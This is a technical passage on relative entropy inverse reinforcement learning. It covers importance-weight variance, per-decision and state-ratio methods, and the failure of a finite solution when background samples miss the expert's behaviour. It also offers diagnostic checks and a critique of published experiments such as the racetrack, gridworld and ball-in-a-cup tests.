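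Tempering inside the gradient multiplies the return by a number below 1 before taking the exponential. In the H-move problem, halving the return reduces the factor at 50 moves from 4.7 million to 194, but it also lowers the predicted average from 40 right moves to 33.3. If the learner then continues until the prediction matches the demonstrations, it doubles the reward weight, which restores the original importance weights and their variance.

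Tempering the whole weight, including the ratio, also changes the baseline. With an exponent of one half, the weighted samples represent a baseline proportional to the geometric mean of U and π at each trajectory, so the learned reward partly describes how the expert differs from the sampling policy.

Slack in the constraints limits the reward weights more explicitly, because the user chooses the size of the mismatch in advance. A slack of 6.7 right moves in 50 lets the learner stop at a predicted average of 33.3, where the factor is 194, but the resulting reward is weaker.

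### Short segments

Another remedy is to cut each trajectory into short segments and treat each segment as a separate trajectory. Cutting 50 moves into five segments of ten reduces the factor from 4.7 million to 22 and gives five times as many samples. In the H-move problem this causes no bias, because the moves are independent of each other.

In most tasks, however, an action matters because of what it leads to. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to open a door, for no immediate reward, and then receives a reward of 3 if the door is open. With a uniform baseline, the agent opens the door with probability e³/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.95 under the target distribution. If opening a door is a feature, a learner that uses only the first step will give it a weight of about 3 to account for how often the expert opens the door. That reward produces the right behaviour here, but a robot that used it elsewhere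 would open doors even when that achieved nothing.

The starting states cause a second bias. Segments from the middle of a non-expert's trajectory start wherever the non-expert happened to be, so the dynamics no longer cancel. Resetting a simulator to the expert's states avoids this. In the related problem of evaluating a policy over an infinite horizon, Liu, Tang and colleagues note that truncating trajectories often introduces a bias that is hard to control.

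### Why per-decision weights do not carry over

Off-policy evaluation is the related problem of estimating a known policy's expected return from data that another policy produced, and it has a standard way to reduce the variance. The reward at step t can't depend on later actions, so per-decision importance sampling multiplies it only by the action-probability ratios up to step t. The known policy's action probabilities add up to 1 in every state, so the later ratios average to 1 whatever has happened so far, and dropping them leaves the expected value unchanged.

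The factors in relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning don't have this property. Each step contributes the exponential of its reward as well as a ratio, and the average of the later factors depends on the state the agent has reached. In the door example, the later factor is e³ if the door is open and 1 if it is shut. If the weight includes only the first step, it omits this difference, and the learner predicts that the agent opens the door half the time instead of 95% of the time. To correct this error, the learner would need the average of the remaining factors from each state, which is a partition function for the rest of the trajectory.

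Even where per-decision weights are valid, they don't always reduce the variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) constructs two-step problems in which they increase it. In one, the variance is 0.12 with whole-trajectory weights and 0.24 with per-decision weights. This can happen because the terms in the sum can become more strongly correlated, even though each has a smaller or equal variance. The advantage of per-decision weights is more dependable over long horizons, where the variance of whole-trajectory weighting grows exponentially under mild assumptions, while in some cases the per-decision variance grows only with the square of the horizon.

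### Ratios between states

Liu, Tang and colleagues remove the product. They weight each step by the ratio for its action alone, multiplied by how often the policy of interest visits the state relative to the sampling policy. On the ring of states, both policies visit every state equally often, so the visit ratio is 1. With ρ = 0.8, the weight of a step is either 4 or 1/4, however long the trajectory is.

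The visit ratios are usually unknown because they depend on the dynamics. Liu, Tang and colleagues estimate them with a balance condition, which requires the weight of a state to equal the average weight of the states that lead to it, after correction for the actions taken. They search for weights that satisfy this condition on the recorded transitions, and use a second function to find where it fails.

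The state-ratio method was tested on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid with 2,000 states. In the discounted case, the default settings were 200 trajectories of 400 steps each and γ = 0.99. Methods based on products of ratios became less accurate as trajectories grew longer or γ increased. The state-ratio method became more accurate with longer trajectories, because each one provided more transitions. In the worst case, its error still depends exponentially on the horizon, as any estimator's does, but it works when trajectories keep returning to a manageable set of states.

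The method is hard to use in reward learning because it needs the action probabilities of the policy it evaluates. The target distribution comes from a reward, so every update would first require computing a policy for that reward, which is the inner loop that the 2011 method was designed to avoid. When outcomes depend on chance, there may also be no policy that produces the target distribution. State ratios are easier to use after learning, to estimate from the same logs how well a finished policy would score.

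### Ratios between single steps

Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, learns the reward from single transitions. In this model, the agent chooses the distribution of its next state directly and pays a cost equal to the relative entropy from the baseline transitions. Let b(s′ | s) be the probability of a transition under the baseline and e(s′ | s) its probability under the expert. With the cost on the same scale as the reward, the optimal choice satisfies

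ln (e(s′ | s) / b(s′ | s)) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the value of the state, which accounts for everything that can follow.

The method trains a classifier to distinguish a set of expert transitions from a set of baseline transitions. The log-odds of a well-trained classifier equal the log ratio, apart from a correction for the sizes of the two sets. Uchibe builds the classifier from a reward network and a value network, combined as on the right-hand side of the equation, so training the classifier trains both networks. If states also appear with different frequencies in the two sets, a second classifier estimates that difference. The method needs no action probabilities or planning.

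Without discounting, this is closely related to the relative entropy model. If we add up the right-hand side along a trajectory, each V(s′) cancels the −V(s) of the next step, which leaves the return plus terms for the first and last states. The product over steps therefore contains the same exponential of the return as a trajectory weight. Per-decision weights leave out the average of the later factors, and the value function supplies it. In the door example, V is 3 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut, which gives the correct probability of 0.95.

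Because the agent chooses its next state directly, the model also shares the relative entropy model's bias toward lucky outcomes.

Uchibe tested the method on six Atari games, with 1.5 million frames of play from three people. Purely random play ended the games too early to be useful, so Uchibe built the baseline set by taking one random action in each state that the people had visited. This requires an emulator that can return to those states. Uchibe also adapted the path integral method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues, which weights whole trajectories, to the same data. The adapted method performed extremely poorly, and Uchibe suggests that its sensitivity to trajectory length may be the reason. Using both the reward and the value function from Uchibe's own method led to scores slightly above the human players' in two games, Enduro and Seaquest.

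The comparison does not isolate the effect of trajectory length, because the rival method had to use trajectories assembled from single random steps and leaves out the action-probability ratio. In Reversi, a board game that lasts about 60 moves, the rival method learned a reward only slightly worse than that of a method with a model of the game. It was also the fastest, at 1.7 hours of computing, compared with 4.5 for Uchibe's method and 38.5 for the model-based one.

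Uchibe names dependence on the baseline set as the method's major limitation, since the reward and the values change severely with it. Part of this dependence follows by definition, as with the baseline policy in the 2011 objective. The rest is estimation error, because a classifier learns little about the reward in states that appear in only one of the two sets. Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial One-Class Classification*, combine the method with a classifier designed to recognise members of a single class. Uchibe and Doya (2021), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, instead train a policy alongside the reward, so they do not rely on one fixed set of samples.

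## What happens when the samples miss the expert's behaviour

Importance weights change how much each background sample counts, but they cannot add behaviour that no sample contains. Coverage is the extent to which the background samples include behaviour like the expert's. When coverage is poor, the procedure may have no finite solution, or it may return some reward weights that were never tested against the data.

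### Behaviour that cannot appear and behaviour that did not

Some sampling policies can never produce what the expert does. Suppose that in the ten-move problem the sampler always goes left first and then picks the other nine directions at random. Even with unlimited samples, the estimator converges to the solution of a different problem, in which only nine moves are free. To average eight right moves, the model must go right on 8/9 of them, so the learned weight is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 instead of the correct 1.39.

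The average of U(τ)/π(τ) reveals this error, because it is 1/2 here instead of 1.

A uniform sampler can produce every trajectory, but a particular set of samples may still lack the ones that resemble the expert's behaviour. The average ratio does not reveal this. Collecting more data would eventually help, but it can take billions of runs.

### Why no finite reward fits

Without slack, the procedure stops only when the weighted average of the sampled feature counts equals the demonstrated average f̂. Sometimes no reward weights can achieve this:

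1. Divide each importance weight by the total. The results are positive and add up to one, whatever θ is.
2. The estimated feature average is therefore a weighted mean of the sampled feature counts. With one feature, it lies strictly between the smallest and largest count, unless all the counts are equal. With several features, it lies inside the convex hull of the sampled counts. In two dimensions, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.
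3. If f̂ is outside the hull or on its edge, the two averages differ for every finite θ, so the gradient is never zero.
4. If f̂ is outside, a flat boundary separates it from all the samples. Let u be the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards f̂. Then u · f̂ exceeds u · f(τⱼ) for every sample by at least some gap c. Each unit that θ moves along u raises the approximate dual by at least c, so the dual has no maximum.
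5. As θ moves along u, each sample's weight shrinks exponentially relative to the weight of the sample with the largest u · f(τⱼ). In the limit, that sample has all the weight, or shares it with any others that tie.

If f̂ is inside the hull, then in every direction some sample lies beyond f̂. The dual therefore eventually falls whichever way θ moves, so it has a maximum at a finite θ. The ratios U/π change the weights but not the hull, so more accurate action probabilities would not prevent the failure that occurs when f̂ is outside it.

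The direction u is itself a set of reward weights. A finite solution therefore exists only if, under every reward that distinguishes the samples, at least one background sample has a higher return than the demonstrations' average. This includes the expert's own reward, so at least one non-expert sample must have a higher return than the expert's average under that reward.

Statisticians know the result from exponential families, which are distributions whose probabilities are proportional to exp(θ · f), possibly times a fixed factor. *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) gives the general criterion, which goes back to Barndorff-Nielsen. Bayly, Khanna and Lindsey (2022), in *Existence of maximum likelihood estimates in exponential random graph models*, prove it for models of networks, where the features are counts of structures such as edges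 and triangles. They illustrate the failure with the eight possible networks on three nodes, of which one has a triangle and seven have none. If the model has to match a count of five triangles, the likelihood is e^(5θ)/(7 + e^θ), which grows without bound as θ increases.

Krivitsky, Kuvelkar and Hunter (2022), in *Likelihood-based Inference for Exponential-Family Random Graph Models via Linear Programming*, study a version of this problem with sampled networks. Their objective has the same form as the approximate dual without slack, with networks in place of trajectories.

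### What the learner sees

Suppose the eight background samples in the ten-move problem have 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 right moves, and the expert again averages 8.

| θ | Estimated average | Estimated gradient | Share of the weight on the best sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.20 | 1.80 | 45% |
| 2 | 6.71 | 1.29 | 75% |
| 5 | 6.99 | 1.01 | 98.7% |
| 10 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 99.99% |

The gradient never falls below 1, so θ keeps growing until the program reaches its step limit. The final value of θ is roughly the number of steps times the step size.

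With several features, the ratios between the weights can also be wrong. If the steps are small and of constant size, θ ends up growing in the direction from the hull's nearest point to f̂. Suppose f̂ is (8, 2). If the nearest point is (7, 2.5), the second weight is negative and half the size of the first. If another set of samples puts the nearest point at (7, 1.8), the second weight is positive, so the sign of the expert's apparent preference for the second feature depends on which samples were drawn.

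The failure is harder to notice when f̂ is exactly on the edge. If the best sample has eight right moves instead of seven, the gradient shrinks towards zero as θ grows, so the procedure seems to converge. The true weight is 1.39, but a program that stops when the gradient falls below 0.01 returns θ ≈ 3.0, and one that stops below 0.001 returns 4.2.

Standard software can also miss this problem. In *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, Geyer (2009) fitted a model with 64 coefficients to a table of 128 counts. The correct estimate was at infinity, but the statistics program R gave no warning.

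### How often it happens

In the ten-move problem, a finite solution requires at least one sample with nine or ten right moves. A uniform policy produces such a trajectory with probability 11/1,024, so the chance that N samples include none is (1,013/1,024)ᴺ. The table also shows the problem with 50 moves and an expert who averages 40.

| Moves | Background samples | Average outside the hull | Average on the edge | No finite solution |
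|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 64% | 28% | 92% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.4% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 30% | 45% | 76% |

With 100 samples, nearly all the failures are the kind that looks like convergence. This kind is common because the expert's average is a whole number, which a sample can match exactly. If the average were 7.9, a sample with eight right moves would be enough for a finite solution, but that solution could still be poor. For example, if eight samples had 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8 right moves, the fitted weight would be 2.4, while the exact model gives 1.3.

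The learner needs 64 uniform runs for a 50% chance of a finite solution when each run has 10 moves. It needs about 250,000 runs when each has 50 moves, and about 5 billion when each has 100 moves and the expert's average is 80.

### Why more features make it harder

The demonstrated average can be within the sampled range of every feature and still be outside the hull. Suppose drives around a racetrack have one feature for finishing and another for staying on the track throughout. Some sampled drives finish by cutting across the grass, some stay on the track without finishing, and none does both. If the expert does both in 90% of drives, the demonstrated average f̂ is (0.9, 0.9). Both values are within the sampled range of 0 to 1, but they add up to 1.8, while the two features add up to at most 1 in every sample, so both feature weights grow without limit.

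To show how large this effect can be, Krivitsky and colleagues scattered 100,000 points uniformly in a 20-dimensional cube. The points covered nearly the full range from 0 to 1 in almost every coordinate, but their hull extended only 48% of the way from the centre to one corner. A point on that line with every coordinate at 0.9 would pass a feature-by-feature check but lie well outside the hull. In 50 dimensions, all 100,000 points were on the edge of the hull.

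*Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) reviews and extends results on how many samples are needed to enclose a target point. If the samples are distributed symmetrically around the point, the chance that N samples with d features enclose it equals the chance of getting at least d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses, which reaches one half at N = 2d. Under a mild condition that usually holds for continuous features, no other distribution gives a higher chance.

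The ball-in-a-cup test of Boularias and colleagues had 290 features, with 29 basic ones in each of ten time windows. By this formula, an even chance of enclosing the expert's behaviour would take at least 580 samples. With 500 samples the chance would be at most about 1 in 6,000, and 100 samples cannot enclose any point in 290 dimensions. At those sample sizes, only slack, another penalty or stopping early could have kept the weights finite.

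An expert's average is rarely in the middle of a non-expert's samples, so the learner usually needs more samples. Hayakawa and colleagues relate the number needed to α, the smallest probability that a sample falls on a given side of a flat boundary through the expert's average. For an even chance that the hull contains that average, either inside or on its edge, the learner needs between 1/(2α) and (3d + 1)/α samples. In the 50-move problem, α is about 1 in 84,000, so the learner needs at least 42,000 runs.

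### Weights that the data cannot check

If no background sample contains a feature, the feature's reward weight has no effect on the importance weights. If the demonstrations contain the feature, its reward weight grows without limit unless the slack is large enough. If the demonstrations also lack the feature, its reward weight stays at its initial value, usually zero.

A reward of zero can be favourable. Suppose a track runs beside a cliff, and no recorded drive goes over the edge. The designer includes a feature for driving on grass, and the learner gives it a weight of −1. The ground below the cliff is neither track nor grass, so its reward is zero, the same as the track's. A planner will drive over the cliff if that is a shortcut to the finish.

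The designer could instead have included a feature for being on the track, with a weight of +1. With a fixed horizon, this reward fits the recorded drives equally well, since every recorded step is on either track or grass. The ground below the cliff still has a reward of zero, but that is now the same as grass and worse than track. So the designer's choice between two features that are equivalent on the recorded data determines whether the planner avoids the cliff.

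*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets the level of the reward by fixing the reward's average under a chosen reference policy. The error bound grows as the data's coverage of that policy's actions and states gets worse. The paper recommends using only reference actions that have adequate support in the data.

Features that always occur together cause a related problem. If rough ground is always on a slope in both the samples and the demonstrations, the data determine only the sum of the weights on roughness and slope. The learned reward can then be badly wrong about rough ground that is flat.

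The learner can detect such directions from the curvature of the dual. The second derivatives of ln Ẑ(θ) form the weighted covariance matrix of the sampled feature counts. If this matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, the samples do not vary in the corresponding direction, and changing θ that way leaves their relative weights unchanged. *A Tutorial* (2025), on offline reinforcement learning, similarly requires the smallest eigenvalue to be large enough that the data cover all directions in feature space.

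*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures the error in the reward weights using the curvature of a related loss. The paper can therefore prove that the error shrinks quickly without assuming that the data cover every state. However, the measure ignores errors in directions where the loss is flat, so the guarantee does not cover them, even though they can matter in a new environment.

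*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting problem reward extrapolation error. It raises the reward on recorded behaviour and lowers it on behaviour generated by a learned model of the environment, which discourages the planner from leaving the region that the data cover. But a low reward can then mean either that the expert avoids a state or that nobody recorded it, and the reward alone does not distinguish the two. The method also needs a dynamics model.

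### What slack and other penalties repair

Slack allows a finite solution when some point inside the hull differs from f̂ by no more than the slack in every feature. In the example where the best sample has seven right moves, any slack above 1 is enough. The learned weight then depends heavily on the amount of slack chosen.

| Slack | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | no finite solution |
| 1.1 | 3.0 |
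| 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.76 |

A slack of 1.5 gives nearly the right answer, but the data give no reason to choose it over the others. With ten demonstrations and 95% confidence, the Hoeffding formula gives a slack of about 4. The samples' unweighted average is already within 4 of the expert's, so the weight is zero. The larger slack prevents the failure, but the learner infers nothing about the expert.

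A penalty of λθ² always gives a finite solution, because it eventually grows faster than the dual can rise. In the same example, the weight is about 5 for λ = 0.1 and 50 for λ = 0.01. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead restrict the weights to a ball of fixed radius. With such a limit, a runaway weight would stop at the boundary, so the radius would determine its size.

Neural networks make the problem worse, because a flexible reward can separate the demonstrations from the samples in many more ways. Finn and colleagues report that penalties on parameter size are often insufficient for networks, since different parameters can have very different effects on the cost. They add two penalties on the cost itself. One discourages abrupt changes in the cost's slope along a trajectory, and the other encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration. These penalties suit tasks where the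 expert makes steady progress towards a goal.

Some weights would be infinite even with perfect sampling. If all ten demonstrations consist of ten right moves each, the expert's average is the highest possible, and no finite weight can match it because every finite weight predicts some left moves. A penalty is a reasonable response to limited evidence in this case. Geyer proposes reporting a one-sided confidence interval instead of a single estimate. A right-move probability of 0.97 would produce 100 right moves in a row 5% of the time, so the interval contains all weights above about 3.5.

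### Adding demonstrations to the background samples

Finn and colleagues report that the objective frequently became unbounded when they trained on small batches without adding the demonstrations to the background set.

Adding the demonstrations to the background samples keeps the objective bounded, because f̂ is the average of the demonstrations' features and so lies within the convex hull of the combined set. But f̂ can lie on the edge of the hull. For example, if every demonstration ends with the ball in the cup and no background sample does, f̂ has the highest value in the combined set for that feature, and that feature's weight has no finite optimum.

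Combining the sets also requires the probability of each trajectory under the expert's policy, which is unknown. Suppose we add eight demonstrations, with 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10 right moves, to the eight samples that had no finite solution. The table shows how the learned weight depends on the probabilities we assume for the expert.

| Assumption about the expert | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Same probabilities as the uniform sampler | 0.44 |
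| Moves right 70% of the time | 1.1 |
| Moves right 80% of the time (correct) | 1.4 |
| Moves right 90% of the time | 1.8 |
| Same probabilities as the current model | 2.3 |

With the correct probabilities, the estimated weight is close to the true value of 1.39. If the probabilities are wrong, the estimate moves towards the assumption behind them. So when a user fits a poor density to the demonstrations, the learned reward may largely reflect that density.

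The last row is one of the options in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. It needs no separate density estimate, because the fit becomes a logistic regression that distinguishes demonstrations from background samples. With equal numbers of each, the log-odds are θ · f(τ) + ln(U(τ)/π(τ)) − ln Z. The weights are too large here because only counts of six and seven occur in both groups. If the groups did not overlap, the classifier could separate them perfectly and the weight would again be infinite.

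Demonstrations also cannot replace background samples. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers a learner that has only data from a deterministic expert and knows nothing about where other actions lead. A reward is then certain to be compatible with the expert only if it never gives another action more immediate reward than the expert's action in the same state and at the same time. This rules out many plausible rewards, such as one where the expert gives up something now for a larger gain later, and leaves the learner with something close to copying the expert's actions.

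### Collecting more data

More runs of the same policy help only if that policy produces the missing behaviour often enough. A better policy can help much more than extra runs. In the 50-move problem, 100,000 runs of a uniform policy leave a 76% chance of no finite solution. With a policy that moves right 70% of the time, 100 runs reduce that chance to about 2%.

A finite solution is only a minimum requirement. The original eight samples had one, and its weight was much too low.

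Krivitsky and colleagues describe a procedure for when f̂ is outside the hull. The learner moves the target from f̂ towards the samples' average until it is inside the hull, fits the model to this easier target, and draws new samples from the fitted model. It repeats these steps until the hull contains the original f̂. With a fixed set of samples, the learner can only move the target and fit the model to it, and the result describes someone less skilled than the expert.

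Other experts can also supply missing information. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider many agents with different rewards in the same environment, such as commuters on a transport network. No commuter uses every line, but together they may cover the whole network. The method assumes that all their policies combine a small number of shared patterns, so observations of one commuter help fill gaps in another's record. The agents who visit each state must be varied enough to reveal all the shared patterns. If the assumption of shared patterns is wrong, the method can attribute other commuters' preferences to someone who doesn't have them.

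### Checks before trusting a fit

Run the first three checks before adding demonstrations to the background set, because the combined hull always contains f̂.

1. List the features that are constant across the background samples, and compare each remaining feature's range with its demonstrated average. Treat the weight of a feature that is constant in both sets as unknown, not as zero.
2. Test whether f̂ is inside the hull. Subtract the samples' average from f̂ to get p, and from each sample's feature counts to get mⱼ. Then find the vector z that minimises p · z, subject to mⱼ · z ≥ −1 for every sample. This is a linear programme, which Krivitsky and colleagues solved for 100,000 points and 20 features in 10 seconds. If the minimum is v, the hull extends a fraction −1/v of the way from the samples' average to f̂. The fraction must exceed 1 for a finite solution without slack. It is 0.65 for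 the eight samples whose best has seven right moves. If the solver reports that there is no minimum, the samples lack a direction in which the expert differs from them.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the samples' feature covariance with all θ at zero, after putting the features on a common scale. At very large θ, one sample has all the weight and every direction looks flat.
4. Fit the model again with a stricter stopping tolerance, and then with half the slack. If a weight keeps growing, the tolerance or the slack is determining its size.
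5. Remove the background sample with the largest importance weight and repeat the fit. A large change means that the answer depends on one trajectory.
6. Compute a policy from the learned reward and look at where it goes. If it spends time in states that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the background samples, the data do not support the reward there. Test such a policy in simulation before running it on a real machine.

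## Experiments with a fixed set of samples

Boularias and colleagues reported learning a good reward from ten random trajectories, although the estimates above imply that ten should provide very little information about an expert who acts consistently for 100 steps. Later tests were less favourable or measured something else, so it matters how each study defined success.

### The racetrack and the gridworld

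The first 2011 test was a simulated car race with 5,100 states, each combining a position with one of 25 velocities. The driver can speed up or slow down along one of two axes, or do nothing. Attempts to change speed succeed 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. A car that tries to leave the track stays where it is and loses all its speed. The true reward is 5 for reaching the finish, −1 for going off the track and 0 otherwise. The learner had one feature for reaching the finish, one for going off the track and one that always equals 1.

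The second test was a 50 by 50 grid. Each of four moves succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random adjacent cell. The goal in one corner has a reward of 1, and a random third of the other cells have a reward of −1 each. The agent starts in a random cell.

In both tests, the learner had 10 demonstrations and background samples from a policy that chose actions uniformly. Each demonstration had 40 steps on the racetrack and 100 on the grid. Boularias and colleagues then used the true transition probabilities to compute the optimal policy for each learned reward, and measured the true reward that policy earned per step. On the racetrack, they also recorded the time to finish and how often the car went off the track. They avoided learning the final policies by trial and error because the learning algorithm's errors would have affected the scores.

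They compared the method with three rivals:

- Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, using transition probabilities estimated from uniformly sampled trajectories.
- Maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour better than the alternatives by a clear margin. It normally needs a planner, so the researchers substituted SARSA, an algorithm that learns a policy by trial and error, and ran it at every update.
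- A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the expert's most common action in the closest demonstrated states.

On the racetrack, the relative entropy and maximum entropy methods learned rewards close to the true one, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal. Maximum margin planning did worse because SARSA needed many more trajectories to find good policies. The nearest-neighbour rule became optimal after 100 demonstrations. On the grid, the relative entropy method learned a reward similar to the expert's from 10 background samples. The maximum entropy method did not learn that the goal was valuable, and its average return was zero.

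The methods in these comparisons used different information and amounts of data. On the racetrack, the maximum entropy method was given the states that could follow each action and had to estimate only the probability of success. The nearest-neighbour rule received up to 10,000 expert trajectories instead of 10, but it could not plan with the true dynamics as the others did. For maximum margin planning, the plots show only the number of trajectories that SARSA used in a single update, so the total was many times larger.

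The grid result depends on how the maximum entropy method learned its model. Boularias and colleagues say the random starting cells made the model inaccurate. Ten trajectories contain 1,000 transitions, while the grid has 10,000 combinations of cell and action, so a model that treats each combination separately has no data on at least nine tenths of them. A model that assumed the same success rate everywhere could have estimated that rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. The plots extend to 10,000 trajectories, or about 100 transitions per combination. If the maximum entropy method still earned nothing with that much data, an inaccurate model cannot be the whole explanation.

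Snoswell and colleagues showed that the two entropy methods have the same objective when trajectories are equally long and the baseline is uniform. Boularias and colleagues don't specify their baseline. If it was uniform, this comparison tested two ways of estimating the same gradient and doesn't show that relative entropy is a better objective.

### Why ten samples could be enough

One possible explanation is that the tests required only a rough idea of the reward. Boularias and colleagues don't discuss the question, but the left-or-right problem shows how this could work.

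Suppose the expert averages 80 right moves out of 100, and the learner has ten uniformly random runs. Their average is about 50 right moves, with a standard error of 1.6. The estimated gradient at θ = 0 is therefore about 30, and its sign is practically certain. The learner correctly increases θ but then never stops, because almost certainly none of the ten runs has as many as 80 right moves. The result is worthless as an estimate of the expert's reward weight, but an optimal planner with any positive weight moves right every time and gets a perfect score.

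Something similar probably happened on the grid. A random agent that starts in a random cell spends about 1/2,500 of its time in each cell, so ten runs of 100 steps visit the goal 0.4 times on average. At least 60% of such sets contain no visit to the goal. In those sets, the weight on the goal grows until the slack or a step limit stops it, but it has the right sign, so the planner still heads for the goal.

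The racetrack was also an easy test. The constant feature has the same count in every 40-step trajectory, so it cannot affect the importance weights. Only the feature weights on finishing and going off the track matter, and the dynamics already penalize leaving the track by stopping the car. A planner optimizing only for an early finish would therefore mostly stay on the track.

Learning the correct signs of the weights would not be enough if several features conflicted, but Boularias and colleagues don't list the features they used on the grid. If they used one feature for the goal and one for the penalized cells, the learner had two weights to find. If they used a separate feature for every cell, it had 2,500, and ten demonstrations could not have covered half of them.

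The slack must also have been smaller than the published formula gives. For a feature between 0 and 1, the formula gives a slack of about 25 on the grid at 95% confidence. An expert that heads straight for the corner from a random cell needs about 70 steps on average, so even if it then stays there, its average discounted goal count is only about 15. A slack of 25 would therefore have kept the weight on the goal at zero. Setting δ = 0.05 gives a slack of 3.2, which would have allowed the result.

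Boularias and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 independent trials, but they don't say whether each trial used new background samples. If the trials only repeated the final evaluation, the result for ten samples could come from one lucky set. Comparing the learned weights or predicted feature averages with the true values would have tested the estimator more directly, but they give no figures for either.

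### Ball-in-a-cup

The third test used a toy in which a ball hangs on a string below a cup, and the player must swing the ball up and catch it in the cup. The state contains the positions and velocities of the ball and cup, and the action is the cup's acceleration. Boularias and colleagues considered the dynamics too hard to model accurately, so they compared the method only with the model-free version of maximum margin planning.

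The researchers recorded 17 human movements with motion capture and adjusted the recordings to fit their simulator. Ten successful catches served as demonstrations. The 290 features described the positions and velocities of the ball and cup, their squares, the distance and angle between the two, and whether the ball was in the cup. Overlapping time windows let the reward weight the features differently at different moments.

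The true reward was unknown, so they measured how often a policy trained on the learned reward caught the ball. Searching all possible movements was infeasible, so they started a local search from the other seven recordings, after altering each one slightly so that the ball just missed the cup.

With 1,000 background samples, the learned reward led to a catch every time, averaged over three runs. Maximum margin planning needed more samples.

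This task was harder than the other two because it had continuous states and many features, but the test was again lenient. The search started close to a human catch, so the reward only had to improve a near miss. The results therefore don't show whether the reward could guide a robot from a poor first attempt, or whether most of the 290 weights were right. The number of attempts was probably also small. If each run used all seven starting movements, 21 catches in 21 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 87%, even if the attempts were independent.

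### Scoring a reward by the behaviour it predicts

Another way to judge a learned reward is to calculate how probable it makes the expert's actions. This probability depends on the size of the weights as well as their direction, so it can reveal errors that don't change an optimal planner's actions. *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Jain, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) used this measure to compare the relative entropy method with methods that fit the expert's action probabilities directly.

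Jain and colleagues' first task was a five-by-five grid with cells of five colours. The expert walked to the nearest corner and avoided blue cells. In one version every move succeeded, and in the other the agent slipped sideways 10% of the time. Removing repeated trajectories left 12 demonstrations for the first version and 14 for the second.

Two of their methods need no transition probabilities or non-expert trajectories. Q-averaging estimates the value of an action as if later actions were random, and Q-softmax gives more weight to better later actions. The relative entropy method received extra trajectories from a random policy. The scores are log-likelihoods averaged over 30 trials, so values closer to zero are better.

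| Method | Score without slips | Weight on blue | Score with slips | Weight on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with the true model | −36.5 | −49 | −45.1 | −72 |
| Q-averaging | −29.3 | 0.03 | −40.5 | 151 |
| Q-softmax | −40.4 | 0.02 | −57.4 | 11 |
| Relative entropy | −43.6 | −3.1 | −72.1 | −0.5 |

The relative entropy method has the worst score in both versions. However, it is the only model-free method that gives blue a clearly negative weight without slips, and its average weight is still negative with them. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the random trajectories, which visited blue cells that the expert avoided. With slips, the expert sometimes landed on blue by accident, and Q-averaging could not identify these landings as unwanted. It got the best score although its reward treats blue as desirable.

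The scoring also put the relative entropy method at a disadvantage. Jain and colleagues multiplied the value of each action by 0.01 before converting values to probabilities, whereas the relative entropy model uses the return without rescaling. With slips, the method's largest reward weight was about 2, so the scoring made good and bad moves almost equally likely. A policy that chose randomly among the four actions would score −72.1 on 52 moves, or 3.7 per demonstration. The method's score varied by only 0.01 between trials, although the weights varied much more. The low score therefore probably reflects the scale of the weights. Multiplying them all by 100 would have changed the score without changing the optimal policy.

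The three other methods choose their weights by maximising this score on the same trajectories. The relative entropy method maximises a different objective and needed trajectories of equal length. Jain and colleagues extended the shorter ones by repeating the last state and action, which adds to the feature counts for that final state and action.

Their second task used recordings of 260 drivers on a California freeway. They selected 12 drivers who often accelerated while another car was trying to merge, and used a random subset of all the recordings as background samples. The relative entropy method scored −1,920, compared with −1,927 for the model-based method and −1,891 for Q-averaging. It gave a weight of 15.9 to accelerating ahead of a merging truck and almost none to safety or travel time. Jain and colleagues conclude that the data contain too little evidence for this preference, because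 their own methods scored better without it.

The background samples suggest two other explanations for the weight. If the 12 drivers accelerated ahead of trucks more than other drivers did, the weight could describe that difference. The weight could also result from poor coverage, since few of the samples may have involved a merging truck. It was unstable, with a standard deviation of 7.6 over ten trials.

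*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) tests the method on a map made from a satellite image. Moves succeed 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in forest, so the agent must choose between risky shortcuts and longer, safer routes. The relative entropy method predicted the expert's behaviour less well than maximum causal entropy with estimated transition probabilities. The researchers suspect this is because of how the relative entropy method treats chance.

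A calculation supports this explanation. In the relative entropy model, crossing five forest cells without a failure reduces the return by 5 × −ln 0.3 ≈ 6.0. The goal feature has a weight of 6, so arriving one step earlier would offset this reduction. In reality, five successes in a row happen about once in 400 attempts.

But this test also favoured the causal model, because the researchers used that model to generate the expert's behaviour. They also lacked non-expert data, so they simulated the background samples from estimated dynamics and an estimate of the expert's policy. This produced sensible samples, but errors in the estimated dynamics affected them. The main reason to use the method is to avoid such errors.

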